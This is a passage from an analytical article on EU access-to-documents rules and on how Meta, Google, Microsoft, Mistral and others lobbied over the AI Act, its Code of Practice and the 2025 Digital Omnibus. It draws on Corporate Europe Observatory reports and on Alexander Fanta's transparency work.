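The Irish Times' *The European Commission does not want you to read this article* covers letters that Meta, Google and Amazon wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. The Commission first refused to release them, citing commercial interests, but relented on appeal a year after the request. In an email of 20 December 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's top lobbyist, complained that "regulatory delays" meant Europeans got AI technology later than others. Eleven months later, the Commission proposed postponing part of the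 AI Act.

The newspaper's report does not establish that the two events are connected. It does not quote Clegg asking for a postponement, other people wanted one, and the technical standards were late. To show that Meta changed the law, an investigator would need a specific request from the company and drafts of the law from before and after the request. Even a match between the request and the changes could be a coincidence. Internal emails or an interview with the person who drafted the text could help to rule that out.

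Sometimes a lobbyist's proposal matches the EU's text closely enough to be strong evidence of influence. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* recounts an Investigate Europe story about rules on data centres. Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope proposed nearly identical amendments to keep the environmental data of individual centres confidential, and the Commission adopted their text almost word for word. Finding this match required comparing documents, because a list of meetings could not have revealed it.

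### Fanta's campaign for access, and the changing rules

Fanta has argued for wider access since he began working in Brussels. In March 2018 the EU institutions refused him annual press accreditation because, they said, netzpolitik.org, which is funded by donations, was "not a media organisation". They reversed the decision after protests. Fanta (2018) argued that non-commercial media deserved equal access and worried about small newsrooms that could not rally similar support.

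In late 2021 Fanta, by then a Brussels correspondent with privileged access himself, supported a Commission plan to open its background briefings to journalists outside Brussels. Many correspondents feared job losses and less time for expert questions. Fanta replied in *Brussels journalists should not resist sharing their access*, published by Nieman Reports, that a few briefings would hardly decide whether a newspaper kept its correspondent, and that Malta, for instance, had no accredited journalists in Brussels.

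More recently he has focused on documents. He co-writes the *Secrecy Tracker*, a newsletter by Follow the Money, EUobserver and Investigate Europe about access to EU information. In 2025 he and Jean Comte of the news service MLex started an open letter about delays and heavy redactions, and more than 150 journalists signed it. According to Fanta and colleagues, the two then met Commission officials, including members of the cabinet of Šefčovič, the commissioner whose duties include transparency. They asked the Commission to warn of delays and explain them, name the officials handling each request, and publish its internal guidance on case law. The officials made no concrete commitments.

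The newsletter later surveyed journalists, and 73 per cent of respondents said that the institutions' practices often or always limited their investigations (Nielsen, Sánchez Nicolás and colleagues, 2026, *Secrecy Tracker*). Only 35 people responded, and those with complaints were probably the most likely to respond. A Commission spokesman told The Irish Times that it releases documents in nearly 80 per cent of cases. Both claims can be true, since a document that arrives late and mostly blacked out still counts as released.

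In December 2024, about three weeks after the court hearing on the Pfizer texts, the Commission adopted stricter internal rules, in which it tells staff to follow its recommendations on disappearing messages. Under the rules, it also presumes that whole categories of documents are confidential, so a requester has to show an overriding public interest in seeing them. Privacy International notes that these categories include documents from procedures under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which sets the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. The Commission described the list as a summary of existing case law, but no court had recognised such a presumption for either act.

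This affects records of enforcement more than records of lobbying on a new bill, and the category doesn't mention the AI Act or its AI Office. It could still hide how hard a company fights a law after failing to get the wording it wanted. Access Info, the former Parliament official Emilio De Capitani and the legal scholar Päivi Leino-Sandberg have challenged the rules in court, as has the environmental group ClientEarth. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reported that Anjinho also objected to the presumption in May 2026, in a case about the platform X.

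Regulation 1049/2001 itself has not changed. The Commission dropped a long-stalled reform of it in 2025, and in January 2026 Parliament's civil liberties committee asked for a new proposal with fewer exceptions. Parliament and the Council are also working on an information security law that the Commission proposed in 2022. The draft would apply a "need to know" test even to ordinary working papers. The Commission says it needs common rules to protect confidential information from growing threats, while Transparency International EU fears the law could end access to documents. Some members of Parliament have proposed amendments to remove the test.

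Requests to national governments may become harder too. In July 2026 Nielsen and colleagues reported that Germany's governing coalition planned to limit the country's freedom-of-information law to residents with a "legitimate interest" and to raise fees. Some Social Democrats in parliament opposed the plan, but the government had not withdrawn it.

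## How does his work relate to that of Corporate Europe Observatory and other investigators?

Corporate Europe Observatory, often working with the German group LobbyControl, has published far more on AI Act lobbying than Fanta has. The two groups have cited him at least once, for his research on Google's payments to the press. Their joint report, *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021), argues that technology companies use sponsorship to appease traditional media, and a footnote refers readers to "The Publishers' Patron". Fanta wrote that article, an early analysis of Google's news grants, before his longer study of 2020. In it, he found that non-profit newsrooms rarely got money. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, republished the article.

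Corporate Europe Observatory's three main reports on the AI Act and its 2025 report on the Code of Practice do not mention Fanta, netzpolitik.org or Follow the Money in their text. The group credits other reporters, such as Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the negotiations closely. Fanta is not known to have published an investigation of company lobbying on the Act that the group could have cited, so the omission does not suggest a snub. He and the two groups are also not known to have worked on an investigation together or to have criticised each other.

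Their work overlaps on the 2019 ethics guidelines. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), Corporate Europe Observatory's first big report on the Act, repeats Thomas Metzinger's complaint about the deleted "red lines" and adds that nine of the expert group's academics and civil-society members had funding ties to large technology companies. Luciano Floridi, one of the academics who had opposed the section on long-term risks, joined a short-lived Google advisory council while serving on the EU group. He has said he saw no conflict of interest, and there is no evidence that Google cared about that section. Still, the group's academics were less separate from industry than a count of company seats suggests.

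Fanta and the campaigners also use the same tools. LobbyControl's profile on AsktheEU.org, *Lobby Control*, lists about eleven requests. One was about Google's October 2023 meeting with Commissioner Věra Jourová, and Fanta had requested records of an earlier one. He often pursues a single exchange for years, while Corporate Europe Observatory more often collects records of hundreds of meetings and looks for a pattern. On the day of the court's ruling on the Pfizer texts, for example, Fanta filed a new request for them, *Pfizer text messages*, and the Commission again had none to give him.

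Fanta and Corporate Europe Observatory differ more in their aims than in their methods. Corporate Europe Observatory calls itself a research and campaign group, and in *Big Tech’s last-minute blitz is further diluting the AI Act* (2023) its researcher Bram Vranken called for restrictions on large technology companies' access to the EU institutions. Its campaigning shows in its language, such as the heading "An act with no teeth left", which it used weeks before negotiators had agreed on the Act. But the group also publishes documents and explains how it counts meetings, so readers can check its figures without sharing its politics.

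A reporter has more freedom to follow a story that doesn't suit a campaign, as Köver and Fanta did when they reported the academics' part in the 2019 deletions. Fanta openly campaigns for access to documents, but he has no known programme for what AI law should contain.

### Counting meetings and money

Corporate Europe Observatory's best-known figures are shares of meetings, and each share covers a different group of officials or a different period.

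| Report | Meetings on AI that it counted | Total | With companies and trade associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Members of Parliament, 2019 to mid-January 2023 | 1,012 | 56% |
| November 2023 | Members of Parliament, January to 12 October 2023 | 277 | 67% |
| November 2023 | Senior Commission officials, 2023 up to the report | 97 | 87% |
| March 2024 | High-level Commission officials, 2023 | Not given | 78% |

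The activists behind Parltrack, a site that tracks the European Parliament's work, collected the meetings that members had published. Researchers then picked out those whose descriptions mentioned AI. Google had the most meetings in the first period, with 28, but the consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18, ahead of Microsoft with 14. Civil-society groups told Schyns that Parliament was more receptive to them than the Council.

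Schyns acknowledges that the meeting data is incomplete. Only the members leading work on a law had to report meetings, and some did so only after she contacted them. Nobody in the far-right Identity and Democracy group reported any. Assistants did not have to report theirs, although one told her that successful lobbyists prefer to meet the people who do the drafting. The rise from 56% to 67% may therefore partly reflect changes in who reported.

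The two Commission figures are harder to reconcile. Corporate Europe Observatory's November 2023 report, *Byte by byte*, counted 84 industry meetings out of 97. For that share to fall to 78%, officials would have needed to hold at least eleven more meetings, all with people outside industry. That is possible in the last weeks of a negotiation, but Corporate Europe Observatory may also have changed how it counted. Companies had most of the meetings by either count.

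Members of the centre-right EPP and liberal Renew groups held 61% of the industry meetings in the first count but only 23% of those with civil society. Companies may have persuaded these members, or may have met politicians who already agreed with them.

The spending figures come from the Transparency Register, and few people check what organisations declare there. Bank and colleagues used the lower end of most declared ranges and estimated that the digital industry was spending €97 million a year on lobbying in 2021. Agence Europe reported that the total rose to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. Meta now declares €10 million, up from about €5.5 million in 2021. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French AI developer Mistral AI have also begun lobbying in Brussels.

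Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent a combined €35 million or more on lobbying in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch research centre on multinational companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the most recent total for all industries at no less than €381.7 million for 2026, up 7.8% in a year, as reported in AFP's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026). Neither sum is for the AI Act alone. The EU was also writing or revising laws on platforms, competition and data, which gave technology companies many other reasons to spend more.

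### What companies asked for

Schyns obtained a paper that Google sent the Commission in July 2022. In it, Google argued that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and could hardly meet the rules for high-risk systems. Microsoft told the Czech presidency of the Council that the Act needed no section on general-purpose systems. Both companies thought the duties should fall on whoever adapted a model for a risky use.

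OpenAI made a similar case that September, arguing in a paper that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. TIME magazine obtained the paper from the Commission and reported on it in June 2023. TIME also found that Parliament's text contained some changes OpenAI had proposed.

Some of the lobbying came through other organisations. BSA, a software lobby group that Microsoft helped to create, organised a letter against the proposals on general-purpose AI. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some small firms in his network to sign it. The alliance advised them not to, because the letter's approach would leave small firms with the cost of compliance. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, signed the letter. It said it forms its positions with its start-up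 members and that many European start-ups would also face the new duties.

For its November 2023 report, Corporate Europe Observatory used Swedish freedom-of-information law to get papers that companies had sent to governments during the trilogue. Meta had sent a 134-page document of a kind that a small charity could hardly produce. It set out the three institutions' versions side by side, as the negotiators' own working document did, but Meta put its own wording in the column for the agreed text.

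In a paper dated 13 October 2023, Microsoft asked negotiators to cover only the most capable models. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a separate tier for such models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge. It probably did, though such details often circulate in Brussels before publication.

### Did lobbying weaken the AI Act?

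The answer depends partly on the version one starts from. The final law is stricter on model developers than the Commission's 2021 proposal, but weaker than Parliament's version of June 2023. The requests in the documents had mixed success:

| Request | What the final Act contains |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2022: no section on general-purpose AI | A chapter on general-purpose models |
| Google and Microsoft, 2023: no duty to disclose copyrighted training material | A copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
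| Google, October 2023: no separate tier for advanced models | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
| Microsoft, October 2023: duties only for the most capable models | The heaviest duties only for these, basic duties for the others |
| Several companies, 2023: let companies judge whether their own systems are high-risk | Companies may do so for listed uses, under set conditions |

The companies lost the first three points and won at least part of the last two. Schyns had expected them to do better. In February 2023 she thought the trilogue was highly unlikely to produce strict obligations for general-purpose AI, and predicted that legislators would postpone the question. Four months later Parliament voted for such obligations, and some of them survived the trilogue. ChatGPT had made the subject too prominent to postpone, despite the companies' lobbying.

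The last row of the table is the strongest evidence of industry influence. Under the Commission's proposal, a system in a listed field such as employment was automatically high-risk. Uber and others objected, and Parliament and then the Commission proposed exceptions that companies would apply themselves. Parliament's lawyers criticised the compromise because it left producers so much discretion. But the exceptions are also a fairly obvious answer to a real problem, since some software used in hiring only does low-risk tasks such as sorting files.

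France and Germany influenced the changes to the rules for models at least as much as the American companies did. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), working with LobbyControl and the French group Observatoire des Multinationales, concluded that Mistral AI and the German start-up Aleph Alpha had "tipped the scales". Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. It argued in its papers that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the models, and the German government took up this argument.

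Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had called for more regulation while in office in 2022. Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French start-up, attended a dinner with President Macron to which Mistral was also invited. He wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the state announce it the next. Few lobbyists describe their success so openly, although Polu may have overestimated his influence.

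France's position is hard to explain by American lobbying alone. In 2022, when it held the Council presidency, France proposed requirements for general-purpose AI, but by the autumn of 2023 it was resisting those Parliament proposed. A presidency has to look for compromises, so the first proposal may not have been what France wanted. But by 2023 Mistral had also been founded and had raised €105 million, and France hoped for a European competitor to ChatGPT. A government with that aim might have opposed the requirements even if Google and Microsoft had not lobbied.

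The start-ups' lobbying and the governments' industrial policy are difficult to separate, because each encouraged the other. Mistral offered politicians the national champion they were already looking for. After Microsoft's €15 million investment in Mistral was announced in February 2024, Bertuzzi asked whether the deal had been prepared during the AI Act negotiations, and reported that many people involved had noticed the American companies' lobbying fade towards the end. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. No evidence has emerged that it did, and Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules.

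Governments also wanted wide exceptions for the police and national security, and Investigate Europe reported in early 2025 that France had led this effort in the Council. Technology companies may profit when police forces buy AI, but interior ministries would likely have wanted fewer restrictions even without lobbying.

Lobbying probably weakened the duties on model developers compared with Parliament's plan, with European start-ups and their governments having the most influence at the end. The evidence that American companies caused any particular change is weaker, because they asked for so much that some of their requests were likely to match the result by chance.

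### The Code of Practice

The evidence is better for the Code of Practice, because its drafts appeared one after another and companies commented on each. Euronews (2025) reported that thirteen experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting from September 2024, and that about 1,000 participants could send comments. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (April 2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl describe how model developers also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Other participants could not attend these, and sources said they never got the promised minutes. In the larger meetings they submitted questions through an app and could not unmute themselves.

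Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. Both complaints can be true, because a few companies in a small workshop may have more influence than hundreds of organisations in a video call. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found the drafting too fast and too technical to follow easily.

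Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk for developers to consider. The second draft had required developers to check for it, and the third draft, which followed these requests, made it optional. The identical wording suggests that the two competitors coordinated, or at least worked from the same text.

The drafters could also have moved discrimination for legal reasons. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and simple models can discriminate too. The companies made this kind of argument when they said the draft went beyond the Act. They may have got their way because they had a point, which would still be successful lobbying, though less sinister.

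The third draft also softened the rules on copyright. Developers no longer had to do "due diligence" on third-party datasets, only to make reasonable efforts to get adequate information about them. Companies and BusinessEurope had pressed hard for this change, and BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter. The US government was also applying pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped write the Act worried that the Commission would dilute its rules to satisfy American companies and the Trump administration.

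Corporate Europe Observatory also found that consultants helping the AI Office with the code had business ties to model developers. The lead contractor, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the group that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, so they had some influence over what the drafters read but did not write the code. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks. Its two partners did not reply, and the Commission had not replied by publication.

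### The Digital Omnibus and the companies' replies

In *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's November 2025 proposals with technology companies' requests and concluded that the Commission had adopted many of the companies' main arguments. They also accused Meta and Google of courting the far right in the European Parliament. In The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*, Vranken said the companies did so largely because the far right supported deregulation. If so, the contacts would be fairly ordinary lobbying, since companies usually seek out members who might vote their way.

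The companies have said little in their defence. Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* reports that Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond to its invitation to comment, and that the trade association CCIA declined. DigitalEurope, TikTok, Apple and others rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claims, but mainly those in a separate report on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law. In 2023, Google and Meta also did not answer Schyns, and Microsoft said it was "unable to accommodate" her request. Outsiders therefore lack the companies' account of what they asked for and why, though the companies' silence does not confirm the accusations.

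The late technical standards also gave the Commission its own reason to postpone parts of the AI Act. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported that companies found the deregulation in the wider package too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

The part on data protection shows how quickly a lobbying success can be reversed. In March 2026 Martin Ruby, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, emailed a Danish official. He had heard that the Council, under Cyprus's presidency, was withdrawing some of the Commission's proposals, and he wanted to discuss it. Duffy (2026) published the email in October in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, as part of joint research with Corporate Europe Observatory. By then Ireland held the presidency, and governments had agreed, with German support, on a text that restored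 many of the proposals.

Duffy attributes the reversal to a large lobbying campaign. The email shows that Meta was following closed talks and worried about them. But Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had already promised at a September 2025 ceremony honouring OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give AI the training data it needs. Companies may have helped form that view, but by the spring of 2026 Meta did not have to persuade him.
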